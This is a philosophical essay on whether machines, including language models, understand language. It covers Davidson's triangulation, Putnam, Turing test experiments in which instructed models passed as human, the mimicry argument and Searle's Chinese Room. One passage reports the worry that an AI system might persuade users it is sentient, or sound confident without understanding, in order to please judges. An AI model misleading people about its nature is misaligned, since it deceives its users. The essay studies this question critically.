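Davidson tried to bring other people into the argument by asking which cause a thought is about. When a child says "cow", the causes include the cow, the light that reached her eyes, the activity of her retinas, and whatever produced the cow. All of these regularly precede the word, so we need a reason for saying that it is about cows rather than retinas.

Davidson's reason involves a second person. The child's mother notices that the child makes similar sounds, and that a cow is there each time. She smiles, or says "No, that's a horse." The child responds both to the animal and to her mother's reaction. If we trace the causes of the mother's and the child's responses back, the two chains meet at the cow. Davidson calls this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of finding how far away something is by sighting it from two places. If there were only one creature,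 he says, nothing would determine whether it was responding to the cow or to its own sensory surfaces.

Davidson also thinks that belief requires a second person, because to have a belief, one must grasp that it could be false. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made a mistake from our point of view, but it can't think that it has made one. He argues that a creature can come to grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be only by communicating with another creature about things they both perceive. This is less demanding than some versions of the community view, because the two need not use the same words. One can say "cow" and the other "vache", provided each understands the other.

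This is why Davidson took knowledge of other minds to be as basic as knowledge of one's own. On his view, Descartes could not have had any thoughts to start from unless he already knew of other people and of a world he shared with them. But he could not have started from other people instead, because we understand what others think by matching their words and actions with sentences of our own. Sosa (2009), in *Knowledge of Self, Others, and World*, calls the three kinds of knowledge coordinate, since none has priority. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson says that this dismisses the sceptic rather than answering him, because if Davidson is right, the sceptic's doubt has no coherent content.

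The main objection is that adding a second creature does not narrow the causes down to one either. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, imagines two people watching the television news who make the same exclamation. The screen is a cause of both exclamations, but so is everything behind it in the causal chain, including the broadcast signal, the studio and the event on the other side of the world. Davidson's second viewer does rule out the retinas as a common cause, because the activity in one person's retinas did not cause the other to exclaim. But all the causes from the screen outwards remain.

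We would naturally say that the two viewers were exclaiming at the event, because that is what people notice. Ludwig replies that Davidson can't appeal to what people notice, since he wanted to work out what thoughts are about from non-psychological facts. And if he could appeal to it, we might equally say that a child on her own was responding to the cow, because cows are what children notice.

Ludwig also doubts that the idea of a mistake has to come from someone else. A walker who mistakes a small withered tree on a hillside for a man has to give up a belief when she comes closer, although nobody has corrected her. Davidson answers that we can't be surprised unless we already grasp that we might have been wrong, so surprise can't explain how we came to grasp it. But this objection would also apply to correction by other people, since a child can't take her mother's "No" as a correction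 unless she grasps that she might have been wrong.

Ludwig also argues that having a concept means being able to apply it in the right circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. This point matters more for the dispute with the solipsist, because even if Davidson is right that thought requires language, a thinker may only need to be *able* to communicate, without ever having met anyone.

### The same demand on machines

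In the chapter about the brains, Putnam also imagines a machine that converses perfectly. It can talk about apples, fields and steeples, but it has no eyes, ears or hands, and could not recognise an apple put in front of it. People have rules that take them from seeing an apple to saying "There's an apple", and from saying "I'll buy some apples" to going out and buying them. The machine's rules only take it from words to other words. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concludes that the machine's talk of apples doesn't refer to apples, just as the ant's line doesn't refer to Churchill.

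Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in "Turing's Test" (1990), about the test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. He accepts that good answers in English are no accident, and that the judge is right to take them as meaningful. But perhaps only the programmer knew what the words were about, and gave the machine nothing but connections between words. The judge can't tell, because the test conceals too much. Davidson wants the machine in view so that the judge can do what triangulation requires, and watch how the machine's words depend on things they can both observe.

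For Davidson, giving a computer a camera would not be enough to make its words refer. Suppose its makers have programmed it to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. Davidson says that if it has never encountered a dog before, it does not mean *dog* by the word. He compares it to a man who learned "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not. If the man now calls a real dog a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word refers to the other creatures.

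For Davidson, therefore, a speaker's history matters, not what it is made of. Learning that a friend was made of silicon would not change his mind about whether the friend had thoughts. But he imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of himself, which philosophers call Swampman. It seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because its words don't come from any earlier contact with the things it seems to be talking about.

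Many people find this hard to accept, since Swampman could ask for a glass of water, drink it and complain that it was warm. He has contact with things but no history of it, the reverse of the woman who was kidnapped last night. If her word "tree" still refers to trees after she has lost contact with them, then present contact isn't always necessary. Putnam therefore can't dismiss his machine merely because it would go on talking about apples after they had all vanished, since she would do the same.

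Still, anyone who uses Putnam's or Davidson's argument against the sceptic must also require machines to have a suitable connection with what they talk about. On that argument, a brain that has always been in a vat can't refer to vats, however well it talks about them, because it has had no such connection with any. This would be so even if the brain were conscious and as clever as we are. So someone who uses the argument can't say that a machine refers to apples simply because it talks well about them. Someone who thinks that talking well is enough can say this, but he must then accept that the brain can refer to vats too, and he loses this reply to the sceptic.

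He might try to keep the reply and still allow that machines' words can refer. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms through other people, so perhaps a machine's "apple" refers to apples through its programmers, or through the people who wrote the texts it learned from. Putnam thought the link through the programmers was too weak, and it is a separate question whether language models have a strong enough one. But if a programmer's acquaintance with vats can give a machine's word "vat" its reference, it can do the same for a brain whose simulated world was programmed by scientists who knew what vats were. That brain could then correctly think that it was a brain in a vat, even if it had always been one. Putnam's argument would exclude only vats that came about by accident, like the one in the Encyclopedia.

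## Inferring a mind from another's speech

Davidson wanted the judge of a conversation to see the machine as well as read its answers. Descartes thought the answers alone would be enough to tell a machine from a person. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he allowed that someone might build a machine that uttered words, even words suited to what was happening to its body. It might ask what you wanted when touched in one place and cry out that you were hurting it when touched in another. But he thought it could not vary its words to answer whatever people said to it. His second test was whether it could act as widely as we do. A machine might do some things better than us, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from understanding.

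Part of his argument was that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, whereas we can use reason in any situation. He thought a machine that could cope with everything in life would need too many parts to be possible in practice.

Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, asked in his *Discours physique de la parole* (1668) how he could know that the bodies around him, which looked like his own, had minds. Sounds alone were not enough evidence, since rocks echo and parrots repeat what they hear. He took speaking to mean answering words with other words that fit them. Other people kept doing this when he talked to them, so he concluded that they had minds like his.

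### Analogy and best explanation

We can reconstruct Cordemoy's inference as an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill stated in its classic form in the nineteenth century. When someone asks me the way to the station, I say "second left" because I understand the question. When I hear you answer the same question, I infer that you too answered because you understood it. The usual objection is that I am generalising from a single case. It is also unclear which likenesses matter. You resemble me in your answers, your body and your childhood, while a machine may resemble me only in its answers. The analogy with the machine is weaker, but the argument gives me no way to judge how much weaker.

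The other reconstruction is an inference to the best explanation, which Robert Pargetter defended in 1984. A stranger's answers fit questions that I made up on the spot, and they still fit when I change the subject. Her understanding me would explain this better than a recording would, and I can test for a recording by asking something odd. I don't need a large sample of minds to reason like this, just as astronomers didn't need a sample of similar planets to infer Neptune's existence from the path of Uranus.

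But this inference depends on which explanations we have thought of. Descartes considered reason and a separate mechanism for each occasion, but not a machine that adjusts itself to trillions of words of human writing. So a new explanation can weaken the inference even when the answers are as good as before.

### Turing's polite convention

The test that Davidson discussed comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it as a game to replace the question whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) also answered the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view means that I can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. By the same reasoning, I could know that a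 man thinks only by being that man, which is "the solipsist point of view". Two people would then each believe that they think and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, Turing wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Besides appealing to politeness, Turing pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a poet about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing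 doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain answers like these "an easy contrivance".

One can spell out the argument about solipsism as follows.

1. My evidence that other people think is what they say and do.
2. A machine could say and do the same things.
3. The same evidence supports the same conclusion in both cases.
4. So if I refuse to believe that the machine thinks, I am not entitled to believe that other people do.

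Step 1 leaves out much of what I know about other people. They have brains like mine, they learned to talk as I did, and they eat, work and worry. These facts are evidence that they think, though not proof, and I don't have the same evidence about a machine that only converses. So I can withhold judgement about the machine without becoming a solipsist. Turing's reply does work against anyone who says that you could know whether the machine thinks only by being it, and he was probably right that Jefferson would not want to say that.

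In *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, Li (2025) defends a modern version of the argument, applied to consciousness. Li imagines a machine that nobody could tell from a human by observing or interacting with it. Li argues that anyone who denies that the machine is conscious must appeal either to something nobody can observe, such as the felt quality of its experience, or to its material or origin, which we never check when we meet people. Li concludes that we must either treat the machine as we treat people or give up our grounds for believing that anyone else is conscious.

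But a fact can be part of our evidence even if we don't check it every time. We assume that the eggs in a box came from hens without cracking them open, but we would reconsider if we learned that the box came from a chocolate factory. A machine's origin is also much easier to discover than its experiences. Li accepts that we might have to look inside the machine, or at the record of its manufacture, to find out that it isn't human. In that case we can observe a difference, and we have to decide whether it matters.

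We shouldn't require shared biology, though, before inferring a mind from speech. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) imagine aliens who fly spacecraft, cooperate and communicate, and whose bodies may be nothing like ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that species with such abilities have arisen at least a thousand times in the observable universe. We would be inexplicably lucky to be almost the only conscious ones, so they think we should presume the aliens are conscious unless we find a reason not to. Similar reasoning seems to apply to understanding. If an alien asked for our word for rain and then used it properly for a month, it would be odd to say it couldn't understand the word because it had no neurons.

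Schwitzgebel and Pober do not infer a mind from speech in machines that engineers have designed to resemble us, because the design gives another explanation of why the machines talk as we do. Their reason does not depend on what the machines are made of.

### A conversation from a table

The American philosopher Ned Block proposed an especially simple rival explanation in his paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a first message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and sends the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only looks things up, but its answers are as good as the programmers could make them.

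Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, but if just one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10³⁷⁰ to write down, and it takes less than a minute to say a hundred words.

Block's point survives this, because he wanted to show only that intelligent behaviour does not *entail* intelligence. If such a machine is conceivable, and we agree that it would be no more intelligent than a jukebox, then intelligence must depend partly on how a speaker arrives at her answers. This seriously challenges the full sufficiency premise, that whoever uses a language competently understands it. A defender can reply that competence includes acting on words, which the table can't do, but Block could add entries for what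 a camera might see and how a mechanical arm should move. The defender can also say that the table runs out after an hour, whereas a speaker's ability has no fixed limit. That is true, but a speaker eventually dies, and a table could in principle cover a lifetime. Finally, the defender can accept that the table understands, though few people would agree. It seems better to admit that some ways of producing the right words don't involve understanding.

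The lookup table example doesn't refute the weaker premise that competent use is strong evidence of understanding. A patient can conclude that her doctor understands her without first ruling out that the doctor's answers come from a lookup table larger than the universe.

Language models are not tables of this kind either. A training text of ten trillion words contains at most 10¹³ different strings of 100 words, so almost any long conversation will be new to the model. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited, and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Someone could in theory write out a table of a given model's replies to every text up to some length, but the same could be done for everything a given woman would say in an hour, and it would not follow that she was looking up her answers.

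A system can fail to understand without being a lookup table. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who says that a model fills in gaps between the examples it has seen, so it does well on new cases close to familiar ones and badly on the rest. This sceptic can point to models whose performance collapses when someone rewords a problem.

### What happened when people played Turing's game

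Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines reached that level a little later than he predicted. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave people five minutes with a single partner and asked whether the partner was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time.

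In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) then used Turing's own arrangement, which is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. They first released these results in 2025. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each player spent four rounds as the interrogator, with two conversations side by side on a split screen, and four as the human witness. A round lasted up to five minutes, and the typical game had eight messages. They tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games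 with new players, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which was no longer available.

The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online players, 5 minutes | Online players, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with character | – | – | 59% |
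| LLaMa with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without character | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa without character | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without character | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the right instructions, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real humans were. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

An experiment in Finland suggests that a model's success at appearing human does not have to come from whoever wrote its instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 about their experiment and asked it to write the instructions itself. It recommended short, casual answers, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. The researchers expected it to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written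 language. But of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. This counts against Benjamin Bergen's earlier suggestion, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models that can appear human may be less able to work out what that would take. With so few games, though, the study could easily have missed a modest ability among the judges to tell the human and the machine apart.

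People did better in two other experiments. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), they distinguished humans from machines in group chats with 72% accuracy, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. The settings and models differed, and length may also have mattered. The machines in the group chats wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. In Finland, by contrast, the researchers had told the model to match the length of the human answer, and in San Diego nobody could send more than 300 characters.

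These scores are hard to read as measurements of understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could discuss a sonnet and ELIZA could only turn remarks into questions. The people who lost to GPT-4.5 understood English at least as well as it did. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In Finland, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author 23 times and were right twice. The players were mostly judging which partner matched their idea of a person, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Turing's oral examination would be a better test of understanding, because the candidate doesn't have to pretend to be anyone.

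### The mimicry problem

An examiner still has to consider why the candidate gives good answers. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies evolved similar wings because birds that avoid monarchs avoid them too. The wing pattern is therefore a sign of poison in the monarch but not in the viceroy, though a viceroy might happen to be poisonous too.

In Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition of mimicry, the original has a visible feature that indicates some further trait. The mimic has a similar feature, which is best explained by the fact that someone will respond to the likeness, not by the mimic having the trait. Nobody has to be fooled. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic, because its makers copied a sound that expresses an intention to greet when a person says it, and the toy has no such intention.

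They argue that language models are mimics too, though more complicated ones. If a person writes that the capital of California is Sacramento, that is good evidence that she knows it. Pretraining, however, rewards a model for matching what people write, whatever their reasons for writing it. If people had written that the capital was a different city, the model would have said so too, even if the capital were still Sacramento. So the same sentence from a model is not by itself good evidence that the model knows the capital.

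Further training can make this worse, since developers reward the answers that human judges like. Birch and Andrews, in an essay that LSE (2023) quotes, observe that an AI system might have many objectives it could serve by persuading its users that it was sentient, even if it were not. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* therefore says that any signs of sentience in such a system could mean either that it is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us. The same doubt applies to signs of understanding, because people tend to prefer explanations that sound clear and confident, and a system could learn to sound that way without learning the subject.

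Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that we can't infer the trait from the imitated signs without a further argument. They don't claim that mimics lack it. This is enough to answer Turing's point about solipsism, because other people did not come to talk as they do through a process that rewarded mere resemblance to speakers. A child who learns the word "blicket" copies her teacher, but she normally says it because she sees a blicket in front of her.

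Their argument is mainly about consciousness, however, and it applies less easily to understanding. The Sacramento example shows that someone can understand a sentence without knowing the relevant facts. Someone who learned geography from a misprinted atlas might sincerely say that the capital of California is Fresno. She doesn't know what the capital is, but she understands her own sentence. So even if a model's answers depend on what people wrote and not on how things are, it doesn't follow that the model fails to understand the words.

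Mimicry also requires a gap between the sign and the trait. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of copying someone who holds up three fingers: if I copy you, I really am holding up three fingers, not just appearing to. If understanding is an experience, there will always be a gap between it and what a speaker says, but if it is an ability, the gap shrinks as we test more of the ability. The gap is very large after five minutes of small talk, and would be much smaller after an examination that covered many unfamiliar questions and tested what the candidate did as well as what she said.

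### What it takes to imitate well

This suggests that a good enough imitation of understanding might require understanding, which is one reply to the mimicry problem. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and the mistake is exactly what you get if you forget to carry the one into the hundreds column. Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes so as not to give itself away. But to make a convincing human mistake in any sum the judge might choose, it would need to go through something very like the steps of addition, because a random wrong number would look suspicious.

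Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that imitation can produce the real thing. If making a toxic chemical were the easiest way for a butterfly to get a monarch's colouring, the mimics would be toxic. Similarly, the obvious way to behave for years as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that the pressure to have the real trait depends on the audience. Only a machine that really had the trait could satisfy a judge with unlimited insight, but most judges are much easier to satisfy, as the scores for small talk show.

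Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss the results as surface mimicry underestimate what fluent conversation requires. In earlier research with the same game, second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass for majority Finns. Someone who can pass as a member of a group normally has a lot of unspoken knowledge about how its members talk and what they take for granted. But a language model posing as a rock climber got the slang and the facts right and still could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is good evidence that the models have real but uneven competence in conversation. It is less clear that someone who can talk like a Finn must also understand whatever Finns talk about.

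*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) considers the same worry by imagining a perfect actor, whose behaviour is exactly like ours but only a performance. It suggests that we might look inside such a machine and find that its imitation relied on mechanisms with the same functions as those in a human brain. It would then be harder to call the behaviour a mere performance. But the worry is stronger for feelings such as pain, which an actor can portray convincingly without having them, than for skills such as surgery. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but if he could operate successfully on any patient, he would be a surgeon, whatever he thought he was doing.

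The training history that makes us suspicious of a model's speech can also change. Schwitzgebel and Pober grant that models are no longer pure mimics once developers reward them for correct answers or for reaching a goal. For example, if developers reward a model only when its program runs, a program that merely looks right gets no reward. Schwitzgebel and Pober still think models talk as they do mainly because of pretraining, in which they learn to match human text, and that the argument would stop applying only to models trained mainly by interacting with the world.

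That seems too strict as a rule about understanding. A medical student also learns largely from what other people have written, and she has good reason to give answers that please her examiners. Some students pass by learning what examiners like to hear, so examiners ask about a patient whose symptoms don't fit any textbook case. If she can say what is probably wrong with him and why, they don't hold her motives against her.

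## Searle's Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle thought that a computer could pass any test in a language without understanding a word of it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he assumed that the computer's answers were perfect and asked how it arrived at them.

### What happens in the room

Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle uses the name "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories, and that its program explains how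 people understand them. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. Looking only at the symbols' shapes, he can use the rules to work out which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules "the program". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

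He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His Chinese and English answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones. People often forget this half of the experiment. The 2024 Language Log post *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* objects that somebody would have to translate between Chinese and English. A reader pointed out in the comments that the post describes a different set-up, with a computer in one room and an English speaker in another. In Searle's version nobody translates anything, and if someone did, the person in the room would find out what the Chinese stories were about.

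Searle says it is obvious that he understands no Chinese, and this seems right on any account of understanding. He lacks both the experience of understanding it and the abilities that go with it. If someone sent him a note in Chinese warning that the building was on fire, he would look up a suitable reply but would not know to leave.

Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room. He understands German a little, but he says the computer's understanding is "zero". But he admits he has not proved that programs don't explain human understanding, and says only that nobody has given any reason to think they do.

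### The formal argument

The story is about one man, but Searle wanted a conclusion about all programs. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gives the argument in a general form, roughly as follows.

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
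4. So running a program is not, by itself, sufficient for having a mind.

A program is syntactic in the sense that its rules identify symbols by their form, for example as 0s and 1s, without specifying what the symbols stand for. The rules also don't specify what the machine is made of, so Searle says the same program could in principle run on beer cans wired together and powered by windmills.

The Chinese Room supports the third premise, because the man has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. But Searle also calls this premise a logical truth, and defends it with a second story. The man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, since people can interpret them in many ways.

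The second story is less convincing than the first. The woman at the window could just as well interpret the firing of Searle's neurons as chess moves, and he would still think that his thoughts about hamburgers were about hamburgers. The story shows that the shapes of symbols do not determine their meaning, but something else might, such as the history that Putnam and Davidson thought a word needs.

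### Does something else in the room understand?

The most common objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the paper he works on. According to this "systems reply", the system understands Chinese even though he does not.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle says the system can't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

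This last step doesn't follow, because a part of someone can do things that she can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, when parts of our brains solve equations that most of us couldn't solve on paper. Ned Block and David Cole compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with multiple personalities. Two people would share his head, and the one who spoke English would not know what the other was saying.

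Searle's other response is better. He asks what reason we have, apart from its good answers, to believe that the system understands, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that if processing information is enough, we will have to say that his stomach understands things, since we can describe digestion as a program. But this is a poor comparison, because the system can answer questions and his stomach can't.

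Some critics reply that running the program might create a "virtual mind" that understands Chinese and is distinct from both the man and the system. Similarly, a games console can run one clever character and one stupid one, but the console itself is neither. Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. So if anyone here understands Chinese, it is someone with his own life story, not Searle. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Language Log quotes, makes the same objection when he says that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process, himself, with those of another process that he is carrying out.

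The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that all this understanding could exist without the man being aware of it. Cole replies by imagining that each neuron in an English speaker's brain has a mind of its own and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons would find it very implausible that by squirting chemicals at one another they were producing someone who understood English, but they would be wrong. Cole's story shows that the man's ignorance doesn't rule out a mind that understands Chinese, though it gives us no reason to believe that there is one.

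### A body, a brain and other people

Others accept that nothing in the room understands Chinese but think that a different machine could. According to the robot reply, the computer needs a body with a camera and arms to connect the word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who gives the robot reply has admitted that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

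Searle is right about that, but we again can't learn much about the robot from his ignorance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world, but other links might still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the robot smashes up much of Tokyo while Searle, unaware of this, follows his instructions. We would not convict him of murder, because he isn't the one acting. For the same reason, we can't assume that the robot knows only what he knows.

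A third proposal is to simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle imagines the man doing this with water pipes instead of neurons. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation reproduces the form of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

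This version relies less on the man's failure to understand and more on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The rainstorm comparison is also selective, since simulating an accountant adding up a column of figures does produce the total. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how a system is organised. That is a sensible test, but people who disagree about Searle's argument will also disagree about whether understanding depends only on organisation.

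Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Zenon Pylyshyn, replying to Searle in 1980, said that on Searle's view the man would in all likelihood go on talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle doesn't have to say exactly when this happens, just as no one has to say which lost hair makes a man bald. But he has to accept that the man would never tell anyone about the change, because the chips would make him say whatever his neurons would have made him say.

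Finally, the "other minds" reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should accept that a computer that behaves as they do understands it too. This resembles Turing's argument about solipsism. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He says it can't just be running a program and giving the right answers, because that can happen without understanding. This is a good answer if the Chinese room has already established that running a program and giving the right answers can happen without understanding, but it adds no further support for that claim.

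The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Searle's answer may be too short, and raises a problem about evolution. Natural selection favours creatures for what they do. If a creature that understood nothing could do everything we do, understanding would give us no advantage, and it would be puzzling that we have it. Searle could reply that understanding is how our brains came to do these things. A steel pump could move blood around the body too, but that doesn't make it puzzling that we have hearts.

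### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but argue that he has no right to assume the third premise. To show how such a premise can mislead, they imagine someone objecting to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
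2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

The objector supports his third premise by describing a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black. The man does produce waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. The Churchlands think that we know as little about meaning as the objector knew about light, and that we therefore can't tell just by imagining a man slowly manipulating symbols whether symbol manipulation could produce meaning.

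Searle replies that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects for scientists to discover, whereas the only power symbols have as symbols is to cause the next step in the program, so there is nothing more to find out about 0s and 1s. If the Churchlands mean the physical machine instead, research might find something new. But it would be a fact about the hardware, which doesn't matter according to strong AI.

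### Is a running program only syntax?

The dispute now depends on whether Searle's first premise is true of programs while they are running. It is true of a program on paper, but as the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out, a program sitting on a shelf can't even add. When a machine runs the program, voltages cause other voltages, and the answer the machine prints depends on the question. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

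Searle could say that a cake gets its crumbliness from butter and flour, so nobody can make one by following the recipe with gravel. That is true of cakes, but a program that plays chess on silicon chips would play the same game on Searle's beer cans, though much more slowly. His critics think that understanding may be like chess in this respect. A program determines how a machine's states depend on one another, and perhaps understanding depends on that pattern rather than on the material.

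No step in the machine responds to what the symbols mean, but the same is true of neurons. A neuron in my brain responds to the chemicals that reach it, whether I am thinking about hamburgers or about Tokyo. The inventor Ray Kurzweil therefore argued that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains can't understand anything either. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that programs lack, and he compares understanding to photosynthesis and the production of milk. But biologists can explain much of how chlorophyll helps a leaf make sugar, while Searle doesn't explain what in the brain produces understanding and takes it as a fact that something there does. So a system can understand even if none of its steps responds to meaning, and Searle still needs some other reason to say that a running program can't.

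In the 1990s Searle tried a different argument, that a machine is running a program only if somebody interprets it that way. He said that one could interpret the movements of molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. His critics reply that nothing happens to the wall when you type. If you press a different key on a computer running WordStar, a different letter appears, whether or not anyone interprets the machine. So running the program seems to be a fact about the computer, and not just about us.

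This doesn't show that the computer's states mean anything to it. But some philosophers explain meaning by how a system's states are connected with one another or with things outside the system, and both kinds of connection are causal. If either explanation is correct, a running program could have semantics, even though its programmers can describe every step without mentioning meaning.

### A language model worked out by hand

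Searle said his argument applied to any program he might follow, so we can give him a language model. Suppose it has 70 billion weights and is "dense", meaning it uses all of them for every token. He converts the Chinese characters into numbers, does the model's arithmetic by hand, perhaps rolls dice to pick a token, and copies out the matching symbol.

For each token, he has to do roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight:

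2 × 70,000,000,000 = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations

Producing the first token would take him about 4,400 years at one operation a second, without sleep. The weights alone would fill 70 million pages, at a thousand per page.

If all eight billion people alive shared the work on our language model perfectly, they could produce a token about every 18 seconds. Searle imagined a similar arrangement in reply to the Churchlands, who thought that neural networks escaped his argument. In his "Chinese gym", many English speakers each do the job of one unit in a network. He said that none of them would understand Chinese and that the gym as a whole could never learn what the words meant. The Churchlands answer that none of their neurons understands English either. They add that a proper simulation of a brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. Searle is right, though,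 that having many people work at once makes no difference to the computation, since one man could do the same calculations in sequence.

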